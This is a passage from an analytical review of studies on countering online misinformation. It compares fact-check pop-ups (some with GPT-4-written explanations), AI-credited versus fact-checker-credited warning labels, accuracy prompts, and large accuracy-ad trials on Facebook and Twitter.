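The pop-up came in five versions. One gave only the verdict. Two others also said where the verdict came from, one crediting an AI model trained on web data and the other non-partisan fact-checkers, but neither mentioned the details of the claim. In the fourth, GPT-4 explained why the claim was true or false. The fifth described what the headline's writer was trying to make readers believe, using a template that the older GPT-2 helped fill in.

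The researchers gave GPT-4 the correct verdicts rather than having it decide them, and told it to explain each one in fewer than 100 words without mentioning that it was an AI. The version credited to an AI model only named AI as the source.

| What the pop-up contained | Correct judgements, before and after | False posts shared, before and after | False posts flagged by users, before and after |
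|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 55% → 79% | 5.1% → 4.2% | 4.4% → 21.4% |
| Verdict credited to AI | 52% → 91% | 9.6% → 17.0% | 2.8% → 29.0% |
| Verdict credited to fact-checkers | 56% → 90% | 2.4% → 5.6% | 5.3% → 4.2% |
| Verdict and GPT-4's reason | 52% → 94% | 3.7% → 7.3% | 3.1% → 38.2% |
| Verdict and the writer's apparent aim | 55% → 96% | 4.6% → 0.0% | 3.8% → 1.0% |

The pop-up told people whether a claim was true before they judged it, so the accuracy figures measure whether people accepted its verdict, and only among those who chose to open it. This makes the gains in accuracy less impressive. When the pop-up contained only "This claim is false", about a fifth of judgements were wrong or uncertain. One generic sentence about who had checked the claim cut that to about a tenth, and GPT-4's tailored reason did only three or four points better than the generic sentence. Much of the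 benefit of giving a reason may come from showing that somebody checked the claim.

People shared more false posts after three of the five pop-ups, including the one with GPT-4's reason. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that users may have wanted to check the claims with people they trust, which would fit the rise in flagging. If so, these shares should not be counted as support for the claims.

The rise from 3.7% to 7.3% in the share of false posts people passed on may be noise. Before anyone opened a pop-up, all five groups were doing the same task, yet that share ranged from 2.4% to 9.6% between groups, which suggests that the figures are very noisy. The instructions also required people to like, share or flag at least three of the five posts, which real platforms don't do. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the jump in flagging from 3% to 38%.

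A graduate student checked all 373 of GPT-4's explanations and found faulty reasoning in 24% of them, even though the verdicts were always correct. Bad arguments in this experiment could therefore still lead people to the right conclusion. Persuasive arguments for wrong verdicts are a separate danger.

Gabriel and colleagues also had GPT-4 tailor its explanations to a reader's age, gender, race, education and politics. On a four-point scale of helpfulness, people rated generic explanations 2.71 on average, tailored ones that matched at least two of their five characteristics 2.90, and tailored ones that matched fewer 2.61. A platform that tailored explanations would have to collect or infer personal details, and if it got them wrong, the explanations might therefore be no more helpful than generic ones.

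### Percentages, hints and questions

A platform could also show users the classifier's uncertainty. Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Just Warnings*, compared a plain "true" or "false" with a pie chart that gave a percentage. They asked 537 Americans to rate one health post from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true). Participants then saw an assessment from an "AI assistant" and could change their rating. The researchers had invented the assistant and prepared its assessments themselves, so AI was again named but not used.

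The assessments also came with different reasons. Some were about the post's content, such as whether it agreed with scientific databases or used emotional language. Others were about its context, such as the author's history or the number of likes.

People changed their ratings by an average of 3.4 points when the assistant judged a post false and 1.8 points when it judged a post true. Part of the difference probably arose because the posts seemed believable at first, which left more room for ratings to fall. Nobody re-rated a post without seeing an assessment, so the study can't show exactly how much of the change the assistant caused. But ratings moved toward the assistant's judgment for both true and false posts, which would be unlikely if people had only reconsidered on their own.

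Neither the percentage nor the kind of reason clearly changed how far people moved, but percentages (p = .023) and reasons about content (p = .028) made the assistant seem more informative. An overlay that reads "91% likely to be false" might therefore persuade people about as well as one that reads "False", and leave them feeling better informed. A percentage might do worse near the middle of the scale. One participant thought a prediction of 60% true was hardly better than an even split.

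Tang and colleagues report that the exact percentage affected how much people's responses changed when a post was probably true, but not when it was probably false. This contrast is shaky because the numbers of people in the two calculations add up to the whole sample, which includes those who saw no percentage.

The wording of an explanation also matters. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims, 26 of them false. After a first answer, participants could ask for a hint and change their answer. The hints came in eight styles, each shown beside a picture of an animal. The researchers wrote the hints by hand, so the study tests wording rather than AI-generated text.

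For the salt-water post, a direct hint would give the medical fact. A step-by-step hint might explain that bacteria cause strep, that doctors treat it with antibiotics, and that soothing a throat is different from clearing an infection. A Socratic hint would ask, "If salt water cured strep, why would doctors prescribe antibiotics?"

Across all styles, accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. Step-by-step hints raised it by 22 points. The paper is inconsistent about which gain was largest, naming step-by-step hints in one place and direct hints in another, so it is safest to say that both did well. Socratic hints produced no measurable gain, and people spent about 18 seconds longer on them than on direct hints. Socratic hints may encourage thought, but they don't help people who lack the facts needed to answer them.

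Even hints with absurd details, such as noble gases having a "mild nature in society", raised accuracy by 18 points. These hints still contained the relevant facts, and the absurdity may have made people read more carefully. Participants most liked the style that added distracting context, but it did not reliably improve accuracy. Every style raised confidence, whether or not it raised accuracy. A platform that asked users which overlays they liked could therefore easily pick a poor one.

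Sabouri and colleagues call their study exploratory. Its comparison between styles has a serious weakness, because each style always appeared with the same five claims. If the claims paired with the step-by-step style happened to be easier to correct, that style would look better than it was.

### Who gets the credit

*Journalistic interventions matter* (Jia and Lee, 2024) reports a March 2022 survey in which 1,003 American adults rated how effective labels from different sources are. On a seven-point scale, respondents gave professional fact-checkers 4.24, news media 4.12, algorithms 4.02 and other users 3.88. Republicans rated every source lower than Democrats did. The survey measured opinions about labels, and people can be wrong about what influences them.

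The best evidence that warning labels are effective comes from *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024), which pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. They saw true and false news posts either without labels or with warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings were credited to professional fact-checkers, and AI played no part.

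Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that the labels reduced belief in false posts by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced sharing by more than 16%. These reductions are relative, so if people would have shared 20% of false posts without labels, a 25% cut would bring that down to 15%, and a 16% cut to about 17%.

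The Psychologist reports two explanations from the researchers. People may believe a particular warning while doubting fact-checkers in general, or they may worry about looking foolish if they share a post with a warning. Fear of embarrassment could reduce sharing without changing anyone's mind. But *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024), a briefing on the same experiments, reports that belief also fell among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. At least some of them must have accepted the verdict.

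Horne compared the sources directly. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each saw eight posts, half of them false. One group saw no labels. The other four groups saw warnings on the false posts, each group's credited to a different source: the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. Fact-checking organisations supplied all the verdicts, including those credited to the AI tool. Participants rated how much they trusted each post and how likely they would be to share it. Horne converted both ratings to a scale from −1 to +1.

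| Named source | Change in trust in false posts | Change in intention to share them |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.160 | −0.068 |
| Fact-checkers | −0.127 | −0.072 |
| Other users | −0.117 | −0.045 (not significant) |
| Platform | −0.108 | −0.070 |

Every label reduced trust. The AI label reduced it most, but its lead over the other sources was no longer statistically significant once Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. The AI, fact-checker and platform labels had nearly the same effect on sharing. Most people were already very unwilling to share the posts, so no label could reduce sharing much further.

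Differences between sources were much larger among people who distrusted news organisations. In this group, the AI label lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for fact-checkers and 0.20 for other users, while the platform's label had no clear effect. People who trusted the news responded about equally to all four labels. The AI label was the only one whose effect didn't depend on how much people trusted the news.

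Crediting labels to AI could therefore help reach people who reject journalists' verdicts. That would not show that AI is better at checking facts, because every label in the experiment was correct.

Longer fact-checks also seem to remain persuasive when readers are told that AI was involved. Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three online experiments with 3,978 participants. They presented fact-checks either as the work of people or as AI-assisted. The AI-assisted versions simulated AI either writing the whole check or retrieving one that a person had written. The experiments therefore varied the role that readers believed AI had played.

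The fact-checks helped people tell true claims from false ones whichever description they read, even if they didn't already view AI favourably. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a check when they knew that AI was involved. The checks didn't change how people felt about the politicians concerned, so people can accept a correction without thinking less of the person corrected.

"AI" may also be too broad a term for the source of a label. *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?* compared an American AI fact-checker with a Chinese one and found that the country of origin affected how credible people found the flagged news. If a label names a particular company's model, people's opinions of that company could likewise affect how they respond.

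### Did Republicans change their minds about AI?

Two studies of Republicans seem to conflict. In Yaqub and colleagues (2020), a warning credited to AI made Republicans more willing to share false news. In the later study, AI was the most effective source. Republicans may have come to trust AI in between, as chatbots became part of everyday life, but these two results alone don't show that.

NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020) describes the earlier experiment. About 1,500 Americans each saw 12 headlines and said whether they would share the article with friends. According to Bikoff, the headlines came from a set of 72, split equally among true, false and satirical. The false and satirical headlines had a warning in red. The AI version read, "Computer algorithms using AI dispute the credibility of this news." The researchers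 had sorted the headlines in advance, so the warnings were not based on an algorithm's assessment.

Across all participants, the fact-checkers' warning reduced intended sharing of untrue headlines by 43%, while the AI warning reduced it by 22%. The AI warning reduced intended sharing by 40% among Democrats and 16% among independents, but Republicans' intended sharing was 8.1% higher with the AI warning than without a warning. These percentages are relative, so if Republicans would have shared 20% of these headlines without a warning, they would have shared about 21.6% with the AI warning. The 8.1% figure is based only on the Republicans in the sample, and NYU Tandon gives no margin of error for it, so the increase could be due to chance.

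*The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* reports the later experiment, in which Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans 17 posts in a mock feed that resembled Facebook in September 2025. In the posts, invented Republican users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them misleading and five true. Each misleading post was equally likely to appear with no label or with one credited to fact-checkers, other users or AI. Hegemann names AI as a source of labels but does not describe an AI system that wrote them.

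Hegemann counted reactions, reposts and comments as engagement. Her main analysis left out 241 people who didn't engage with any post. This exclusion is less worrying than the one in the Canadian study of blurred posts. Each of Hegemann's participants could see every kind of label, so removing inactive people couldn't unbalance the groups.

Participants engaged with 57.5% of the misleading posts that had no label. Labels of any kind lowered this by 1.8 percentage points.

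| Label on a misleading post | Change in engagement, inactive people excluded | Change in engagement, everyone included |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −2.3 points | −2.8 points |
| Other users | −2.1 points | −2.7 points |
| Fact-checkers | −1.0 point (not significant) | −1.5 points |

The AI label prevented about 23 engagements for every 1,000 misleading posts seen. It reduced engagement by 1.3 points more than the fact-checkers' label, and the gap stayed about the same when Hegemann included everyone or weighted the sample to match the Republican population. It was not clearly more effective than the label from other users. The results contradicted her prediction, made before she collected the data, that the AI label would be the least effective of the three.

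In a blog post on the same experiment, *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) writes that fact-checkers' labels did not reliably change Republicans' behaviour. But when the analysis includes the inactive people, those labels also had a statistically significant effect.

The labels also helped people distinguish between true and misleading posts. Without labels, participants engaged with true posts 1.5 points more often than with misleading ones, and with labels the gap was about 4.4 points. Some of the true posts also had labels, unlike in most of the other experiments, so part of the larger gap may come from labels that confirmed a true statement.

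Attitudes to AI are only one of many things that differed between the two studies.

| | Yaqub and colleagues | Hegemann |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in April 2020 | September 2025 |
| Participants | About 1,500 Americans of all parties | 1,450 Republicans |
| Untrue posts | False and satirical headlines | Misleading statements by Trump, endorsed by fellow Republicans |
| Outcome | Stated intention to share | Reactions, reposts and comments in a mock feed |
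| AI label, among Republicans | 8.1% more sharing | 4% less engagement |
| Fact-checkers' label, among Republicans | 19% less sharing | Under 2% less engagement, not significant |

The last two rows give relative changes, which are easier to compare across the studies, but sharing and engagement are still different measures. In the earlier study, the most common reason for wanting to share a fake story was that it was funny. A warning from "computer algorithms" under a satirical headline could add to the joke. A label on a post that supports Trump instead raises the question of loyalty to one's own side. In the later study, a comment that mocked the post or agreed with the label would still have counted as engagement.

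Hegemann's sample was also younger and more educated than Republicans as a whole. Only 34% of her participants were 50 or older, compared with 65% of Republicans, and 53% had a degree, compared with 36%. Weighting can correct for this only if the older Republicans who take online surveys resemble those who don't.

The figures for fact-checkers are the strongest reason to doubt that growing trust in AI explains the change. If only attitudes to AI had changed, the fact-checkers' label should have worked about as well in 2025 as in 2020, but its effect among Republicans shrank from 19% to under 2%. Republicans may have turned against fact-checkers in the meantime, but differences in the posts and outcomes could also have made every label look weaker.

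Other studies don't show a steady shift towards AI either. *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026), from the University of Colorado Boulder, reports two experiments by Shan, Wattal and Thatcher with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain, using posts from the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. The researchers varied whether AI or a person had supposedly checked each post. AI checks reduced belief in false news more than human checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the news source's reputation. These results differ from both the increase in sharing in 2020 and AI's lead among Republicans in 2025, though the sample is small once divided by country, politics and type of check.

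Horne's May 2023 experiment falls between the two dates. All four labels lowered conservatives' trust in false posts, and the label crediting AI worked better than the one crediting the platform. But conservatives made up only about a fifth of the sample, and Horne found no reliable sign that political leaning changed which source worked best. Distrust of news organisations predicted this better than political leaning did.

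Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users. Chae and Tewksbury sometimes found lower perceived bias, which supports this, as does Horne's result for people who distrust the news. But Republicans were already suspicious of fact-checkers in 2019, when 70% of them said in a survey that Hegemann cites that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. In the study published the following year, the fact-checkers' warning still reduced Republicans' sharing most.

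## Prompts to pause and judge accuracy

A pause prompt can leave users to judge a post's accuracy themselves, whereas an explanatory overlay can appear only after a person or a machine has judged the post. In surveys, a brief reminder about accuracy makes people about a tenth less willing to share false headlines and hardly changes their willingness to share true ones. In trials on Facebook and Twitter, similar reminders reduced actual sharing of misinformation by 2.6% to 6.3%, but on Facebook they had no detectable effect over three weeks.

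### Which prompts need a detector

Accuracy prompts are general reminders, such as a banner or a request to rate one unrelated headline. A platform can also ask about a particular post, for instance whether it is true and how the user knows. Or it can ask users to reflect only when they reach a post that an AI system or a fact-checker has flagged.

| Prompt | Example | Does it need a detector? |
|---|---|---|
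| General reminder | "How accurate is this headline?", about an unrelated story | No |
| Question about the post itself | "How do you know that salt water cures strep?" | No, if the platform asks about every post |
| Reflection triggered by a flag | "Take a moment before you share this", on flagged posts only | Yes |

When a prompt appears only on flagged posts, users who notice that other posts lack it will also take it as a hint that the post is false, so it will mislead them whenever the flag is wrong. On live platforms, these prompts are usually share warnings.

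General reminders avoid this problem. They can also influence the sharing of false posts that nobody has flagged yet. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) point out that such reminders can also influence the sharing of posts in encrypted messages, which a platform can't read. Most of the experiments below tested general reminders or questions about the post, without showing AI flags.

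### The inattention argument

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, blame a meaningful portion of misinformation sharing on people failing to consider accuracy. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most people want to share only accurate news.
2. When they stop to ask whether a headline is true, they can often tell.
3. While deciding what to share, they often don't ask, because the feed draws their attention to other things, such as whether a post is funny or how many likes it might get.
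4. A reminder about accuracy should therefore make them share fewer false posts, without teaching them anything or changing what they want.

Most of the evidence that people value accuracy is self-reported. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) found that most participants considered it important to share only accurate news. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, report that people rate this above sharing things that support their politics or attract attention. But people can easily say this in a survey whether or not it is true, and few would admit to the opposite.

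There is better evidence that people can often tell true headlines from false ones. Pennycook's participants judged true headlines to be accurate far more often than false ones, but whether a headline was true made little difference to whether they would share it. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* found the same gap for headlines about the pandemic. Participants were willing to share false headlines that they would apparently have recognised as false if asked. People who relied more on intuition and knew less science distinguished less well between true and false headlines, both when judging accuracy and when deciding what to share.

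This gap doesn't prove inattention, because someone who knows that salt water doesn't cure strep might still share the post as a joke. A better test is to remind people about accuracy and see whether they share differently, since a reminder gives no new information to someone who knowingly shares a falsehood.

In the 2021 survey experiments, some participants rated the accuracy of an unrelated headline, or said how important accuracy was to them, before deciding what they would share, which raised their discernment. In the pandemic study, rating a single headline on another subject nearly tripled discernment. Pennycook and colleagues also sent private messages about accuracy to more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared news from misleading websites. The users then shared higher-quality news. The researchers observed what users actually shared, but judged its quality by the website linked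 to, not by checking each story.

The same research group later pooled 20 of its experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants. These experiments measured intentions, which the table shows on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Willingness to share true headlines | Willingness to share false headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.396 | 0.341 | 0.055 |
| After an accuracy prompt | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.095 |

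The researchers estimated that discernment, the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines, rose by about 72%. The percentage is large because the gap was small to begin with. Willingness to share false headlines fell by roughly 10%, which gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The change for true headlines was small enough to be due to chance.

The group included every relevant experiment it had run, whatever the result, so unpublished failures can't have inflated the average. The effect was smaller in more representative samples than among crowdworkers, and larger among attentive participants. Both are reasons to expect a smaller effect on people who scroll through a feed without paying much attention.

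The most persuasive evidence for inattention in this meta-analysis is that prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had rated least plausible, with a correlation of 0.77 across headlines. If the prompts had simply made people more cautious, they should have reduced sharing of plausible headlines too.

The effect also appears outside the United States. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* gave each participant ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. Lin and colleagues report that the study had over 34,000 participants and that an accuracy prompt reduced sharing of false claims by 9.4%.

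### Who should respond to a reminder

Pennycook and Rand express the argument as a "limited-attention utility model", in which people weigh only the considerations they happen to be thinking about. Here is a simplified version, with invented numbers:

appeal of sharing = o + a × w × (2p − 1)

Here p is the probability the user would assign to the post being true, w is how much the user cares about accuracy, and a is how much attention the user is paying to accuracy, from 0 to 1. The term o covers everything else that makes the post attractive, such as humour or politics. The user shares the post if the total is above zero.

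Suppose that o is 3 for the salt-water post, and that a prompt raises a from 0.1 to 0.8.

| User | p | w | Appeal before the prompt | Appeal after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the claim, cares about accuracy | 0.2 | 10 | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| Doubts the claim, cares little about accuracy | 0.2 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Believes the claim, cares about accuracy | 0.8 | 10 | 3.6 | 7.8 |

Accuracy prompts stop only users who doubt the claim and care about accuracy from sharing it. Users who care little about accuracy share it anyway, and those who believe the claim become more eager to share it because the prompt draws their attention to its apparent accuracy. How well prompts work therefore depends on how many users of each kind there are, and the rival accounts differ on this.

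### Partisans, believers and people with reputations

*Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* (Fleischman, 2024) reports that reminders about accuracy improved what people shared on both sides of American politics. Some researchers have argued that American conservatives share false political news because it helps their side, in which case a reminder should do little. Two teams that disagreed about this worked together on the 21 surveys behind the finding, which covered more than 27,000 people.

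The meta-analysis supports the same conclusion, since prompts had a larger effect on discernment for headlines that favoured the participant's own party. If partisans had been sharing these headlines without caring whether they were true, prompts should have had the smallest effect on them. Still, prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by only 10%, so partisan motives could explain much of what remains.

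It is harder to stop people from sharing a false claim when they believe it. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* reports that Chinese readers were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had misjudged whether it was true. This fits the idea that people care about accuracy, but it also means that caring about accuracy won't stop them from sharing falsehoods they believe. The readers judged each claim before saying whether they would share it, which may have made them think about accuracy more than usual.

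*Fighting misinformation with truth* reports an experiment with 10,000 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Users often struggled to tell true news from false, but nudging them to think before sharing could reduce misinformation more than fact-checking did. The experiment compared the prompt with fact-checks, so it doesn't show whether the prompt would work better than a verdict credited to AI.

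Prompts and fact-checks both worked much better when users also saw "uncontroversial" true news, which they could reliably distinguish from false news. A hypothetical example shows why this could matter. Suppose people share 20% of all posts, true or false, and a prompt stops them from sharing the ones they don't believe. In a feed full of disputed stories, they might believe 55% of the true posts and 45% of the false ones, so they would share 11% of true posts and 9% of false ones. If the true posts were uncontroversial and people believed 90% of them, they would share 18% of true posts and still 9% of false ones. The prompt would reduce false shares equally in both feeds, but it would reduce true shares much less in the feed with uncontroversial news.

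*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (2023) offers a different explanation of why prompts work. Guriev, Henry and colleagues fitted a model of sharing to an experiment on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. In the model, a measure can change how true or partisan a post seems, remind users of their reputation, or make sharing less convenient. They concluded that every measure they tested worked through reputation and inconvenience, and that changes in perceived truth mattered very little, even for fact-checks. The prompt was the best at reminding users of their reputation while adding little inconvenience.

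In this account, as in the inattention argument, prompts redirect attention, but people think about how they will look rather than whether the post is true. The two concerns are hard to separate because sharing something false can make a person look foolish. The conclusion also depends on the model including the right motives. One test would be to compare public posts with private messages, which fewer people see, though a friend's opinion can matter more than a stranger's.

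Ceylan and Wood put more weight on habits and on the rewards that platforms give for sharing. If people share out of a habit reinforced by likes, a prompt might interrupt that habit only briefly, because sharing would still earn them likes afterwards.

### Asking about the post itself

A question about a specific post is harder to ignore than a general reminder. In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, Fazio (2020) showed 501 American crowdworkers 24 political headlines, half of them false. One group rated how likely they were to share each headline on a scale from 1 to 6. The other group first had to respond to the prompt "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false." Fazio did not flag any of the headlines but told all participants that some were false.

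| Type of headline | Intention to share, control group | Intention to share, after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| False | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| False, seen for the first time | 2.16 | 1.74 |
| False, seen earlier in the experiment | 2.07 | 1.85 |

Explaining why a headline was true or false lowered people's intentions to share false headlines but not true ones. The proportion of people who said they were likely to share at least one false headline fell from 57% to 39%. The fall in average intention was about half as large for false headlines that people had already seen once as for new ones. Fazio suggests that repetition had made these headlines seem truer. If so, prompts will be least effective against the false claims that circulate most, because many users will have already seen them.

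The effort of answering the prompt probably didn't deter anyone from sharing, although Fazio describes the prompt as friction. Participants wrote their explanation before saying whether they would share, so declining to share saved them no work. Thinking about the answer is more likely to have deterred them. On a real platform, users could avoid the question by not sharing, so the same prompt might also discourage them from sharing true posts.

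Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did find that prompts made people less willing to share true headlines. In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, they asked 1,668 crowdworkers whether they would share news headlines. Some participants also had to tick a box saying whether each headline was accurate. Others had to give a reason as well, either in their own words or with a checklist. Again there were no flags, and the researchers measured stated intentions.

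Ticking the box reduced sharing of both true and false headlines, but it reduced sharing of false ones more. Adding a written reason also reduced sharing of both, and further lowered the proportion of shared headlines that were false. The checklist brought no further improvement, although the researchers had expected it to help. They suggest that a platform could still use the checklist by adding up the answers and showing users how many of their friends had doubted a post, and why.

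It isn't clear why people became less willing to share true headlines here but not in Fazio's experiment. Fazio's true headlines were at least as shareable as the false ones, whose ratings did fall, so their ratings could have fallen too. One possibility is that a tick box makes people commit to a judgment, and someone who wrongly marks a true headline as inaccurate would look inconsistent if they then shared it. Fazio also warns that results may differ when it's less obvious which stories are true.

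A box for endorsing a story's accuracy may even encourage people to share true news. Celadin and Capraro, in *Combatting social media fake news by endorsing accuracy*, cite their own 2023 experiments, in which endorsing a story with the words "I think this news is accurate" reduced sharing of fake news and increased sharing of real news. Unlike a compulsory question, which is only a step to complete before sharing, an endorsement lets people tell their friends that they think the story is accurate.

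Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also argue that discernment can hide a real improvement because it is a difference between two rates. Suppose a prompt lowers sharing from 20% to 15% for true posts and from 10% to 5% for false ones. Discernment stays at 10 percentage points. But if the user sees equal numbers of true and false posts, the false share of what they pass on falls from a third to a quarter.

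They prefer the ratio f/t, where f is the rate of sharing false posts and t is the rate of sharing true ones. In this example, it falls from 0.50 to 0.33. It would not change if a prompt halved both rates.

The ratio also shows how small improvements could compound. If everyone in a chain of users shares false posts at rate f and true posts at rate t, the proportion of false posts to true ones after k steps is (f/t)ᵏ times what it was. When f is half of t, three steps reduce the proportion to an eighth. This calculation assumes that doubters are spread evenly through the chain. A post promoting a salt-water cure would not be filtered out nearly as quickly in a group of people who distrust antibiotics. The ratio also does not measure how many true posts the platform has lost.

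### Weaker results and busier feeds

Accuracy prompts do not always work as well as other measures. *Shoves nudges and combating misinformation* tested a direct appeal to users to act against misinformation. The appeal reduced belief in false claims and willingness to share them, but the subtler accuracy nudge did not have similar effects in a head-to-head trial. However, the appeal could also weaken discernment, sometimes harming true claims more than false ones.

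*Combating misinformation*, a test of nine measures on 33,233 Americans, found that many of them improved discernment. This is encouraging for accuracy prompts but gives no reason to think they are unusually effective.

Prompts may also work better for some content than for others. *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes (2024)* tested a prompt on one fake headline and one deepfake, a realistic video made with AI. People who saw the prompt were less willing to share the fake headline privately (p = .021) or publicly (p = .043). The prompt made no clear difference to their willingness to share the deepfake. If anything, they became slightly more willing to share both the deepfake and a real video. The title is more definite than the evidence, because the study tested only one deepfake and could have missed a small effect.

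Prompts may still do less for harmless, amusing videos. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors (2025)* makes a related point about entertainment news, where people may consider how entertaining a story is as well as whether it's accurate. In the simplified model, such posts have a high o, and people may also think their accuracy matters little.

Exploratory analyses by Roozenbeek and colleagues suggested that a prompt might affect only the few posts straight after it. In a feed where one post in eight is false, a prompt that wore off after four posts would cover half a false post on average. In the meta-analysis, by contrast, the effect lasted through sessions of 20 to 30 headlines, though it was somewhat larger for the first four. But those participants were answering one question after another about sharing, and people don't usually use social media that way.

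Mock feeds better show how prompts work among other posts. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* mixed news with social posts and found that accuracy prompts improved the quality of the news people shared, but not of what they liked. People who had seen a prompt liked somewhat more of the false posts, and this increase was statistically significant in some versions. Likes can influence what a platform shows to others, so the feed might improve less than sharing does.

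In another mock feed, where 1,387 participants could scroll past anything they liked, researchers varied how much of the news was false. They had expected their nudge to do less when false posts were rare, but it improved sharing discernment when only 20% or 12.5% of posts were false. The nudge was unusually strong, though. Participants read that spreading misinformation is wrong and that more than 80% of Americans agreed it was very important to share only accurate content, and then they rated a false headline. Users would probably complain if a platform did this before every session.

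### Accuracy advertisements on Facebook and Twitter

Lin and colleagues report the largest tests on real platforms. In January and February 2023, a research team at Meta ran an experiment on 33,043,471 American Facebook users. For about half of them, the team replaced an average of 3.2 advertisements per person with accuracy prompts over three weeks. The prompts included tips for thinking critically, a nine-second video telling people to "check for accuracy", and a poll asking how much accuracy mattered to them.

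The researchers recorded whether users shared misinformation in the hour after the first advertisement. A post counted as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of ordinary users or Meta's own AI classifier had flagged it. AI therefore helped measure the result but played no part in the prompts, which were the same whatever users had in their feeds.

Only 6.5% of the users in Lin and colleagues' experiment had shared any misinformation in the week before it. Among these recent sharers, the prompts lowered the probability of sharing misinformation in the next hour by 2.6%.

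| Recent sharers who shared misinformation | Ordinary advertisements | Accuracy prompts |
|---|---|---|
| In the hour after the first advertisement | 2.19% | 2.13% |
| At any time in the three weeks | 72.53% | 72.51% |

The 2.6% is a relative fall, meaning that about one in 38 of the recent sharers who would have shared misinformation in that hour didn't. Most recent sharers wouldn't have shared any in that hour anyway, so the platform had to show the prompt to about 1,750 of them to stop one. In total, more than a million recent sharers were assigned the prompts, and about 600 fewer of them shared misinformation in that hour. The 95% confidence interval for the relative fall runs from about 0.8% to about 4.4%.

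Users didn't share significantly fewer other posts, so the prompts seem to have been selective. A follow-up survey also provided some direct evidence that the prompts affected attention. People who had been assigned them were 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to recall thinking about accuracy on Facebook. Only about 2% of people answer surveys of this kind, so the respondents may have been unusually attentive.

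Over the three weeks, the effect was too small to detect. Nearly three quarters of recent sharers in each group shared some misinformation, so the proportion who shared any is a crude measure. But the number of misinformation posts they shared fell by only about 0.2%, and the margin of error rules out a sustained fall of 2.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that prompts have to be frequent.

An academic team tested accuracy advertisements on Twitter in three experiments between October 2021 and April 2022. The experiments covered 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality news, tweets about a "deep state" or hashtags from an anti-vaccination protest in Canada. The team assigned half of them to a campaign that showed about three advertisements a day for 8 to 22 days, drawn from 50 different videos so that people wouldn't get used to them.

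The researchers counted retweets that linked to news sites that experts had rated low-quality or, in the Canadian experiment, retweets with the protest's hashtags. AI did not flag the posts. Both measures of misinformation are rough, because unreliable sites sometimes publish true stories and posts with a protest's hashtags can be true.

People assigned to the campaign shared 3.7% less of this content. Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 60% of them, and the estimated reduction among those who saw at least one was 6.3%. The effect showed no sign of fading during the campaign and did not clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans. The campaign did not clearly reduce other retweets, but it also did not significantly reduce the fraction of users' tweets that were low-quality.

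A fourth experiment, on 81,290 less active users who hadn't shared low-quality news recently, found no reduction. When Lin and colleagues pooled all four experiments, sharing fell by 0.8%, which could easily be chance. They argue that a prompt can't stop people from sharing what they weren't going to share, and the Facebook results support this. The reductions of 3.7% and 6.3% apply only to active users who had recently shared low-quality news, so a platform that showed the same advertisements to everyone should expect a much smaller effect.

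It is also unclear whether platforms should focus prompts on users who repeatedly share misinformation. Meta oversampled such users for its experiment. Among those who had also shared misinformation in the week before it began, 7.31% of the control group and 7.21% of the prompted group did so again in the hour measured, a difference well within what chance could produce. Some of these users may believe what they share, in which case a reminder about accuracy gives them no reason to stop.

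Lin and colleagues argue that small reductions in sharing can still matter, because each prevented share means fewer people see the post and might pass it on. They did not measure this effect in their experiments. They also suggest that pop-ups or banners would work better than advertisements, which are easy to scroll past. That is plausible, but a pop-up before every share would also interrupt people sharing true posts, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' results suggest that some of those posts would then never be shared.

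## Share warnings and labels on live platforms

Share warnings appear only on flagged posts, so they should prevent fewer shares of true posts than a pop-up before every share. Facebook and TikTok use them in Europe. When TikTok tested one, users shared unverified videos 24% less often. The two platforms report that users abandon roughly a quarter to three fifths of the shares that a warning interrupts, but some of those users would have changed their minds without the warning. The effect of labels is harder to judge because platforms tend to label posts that are already spreading.

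### From the share button to the post

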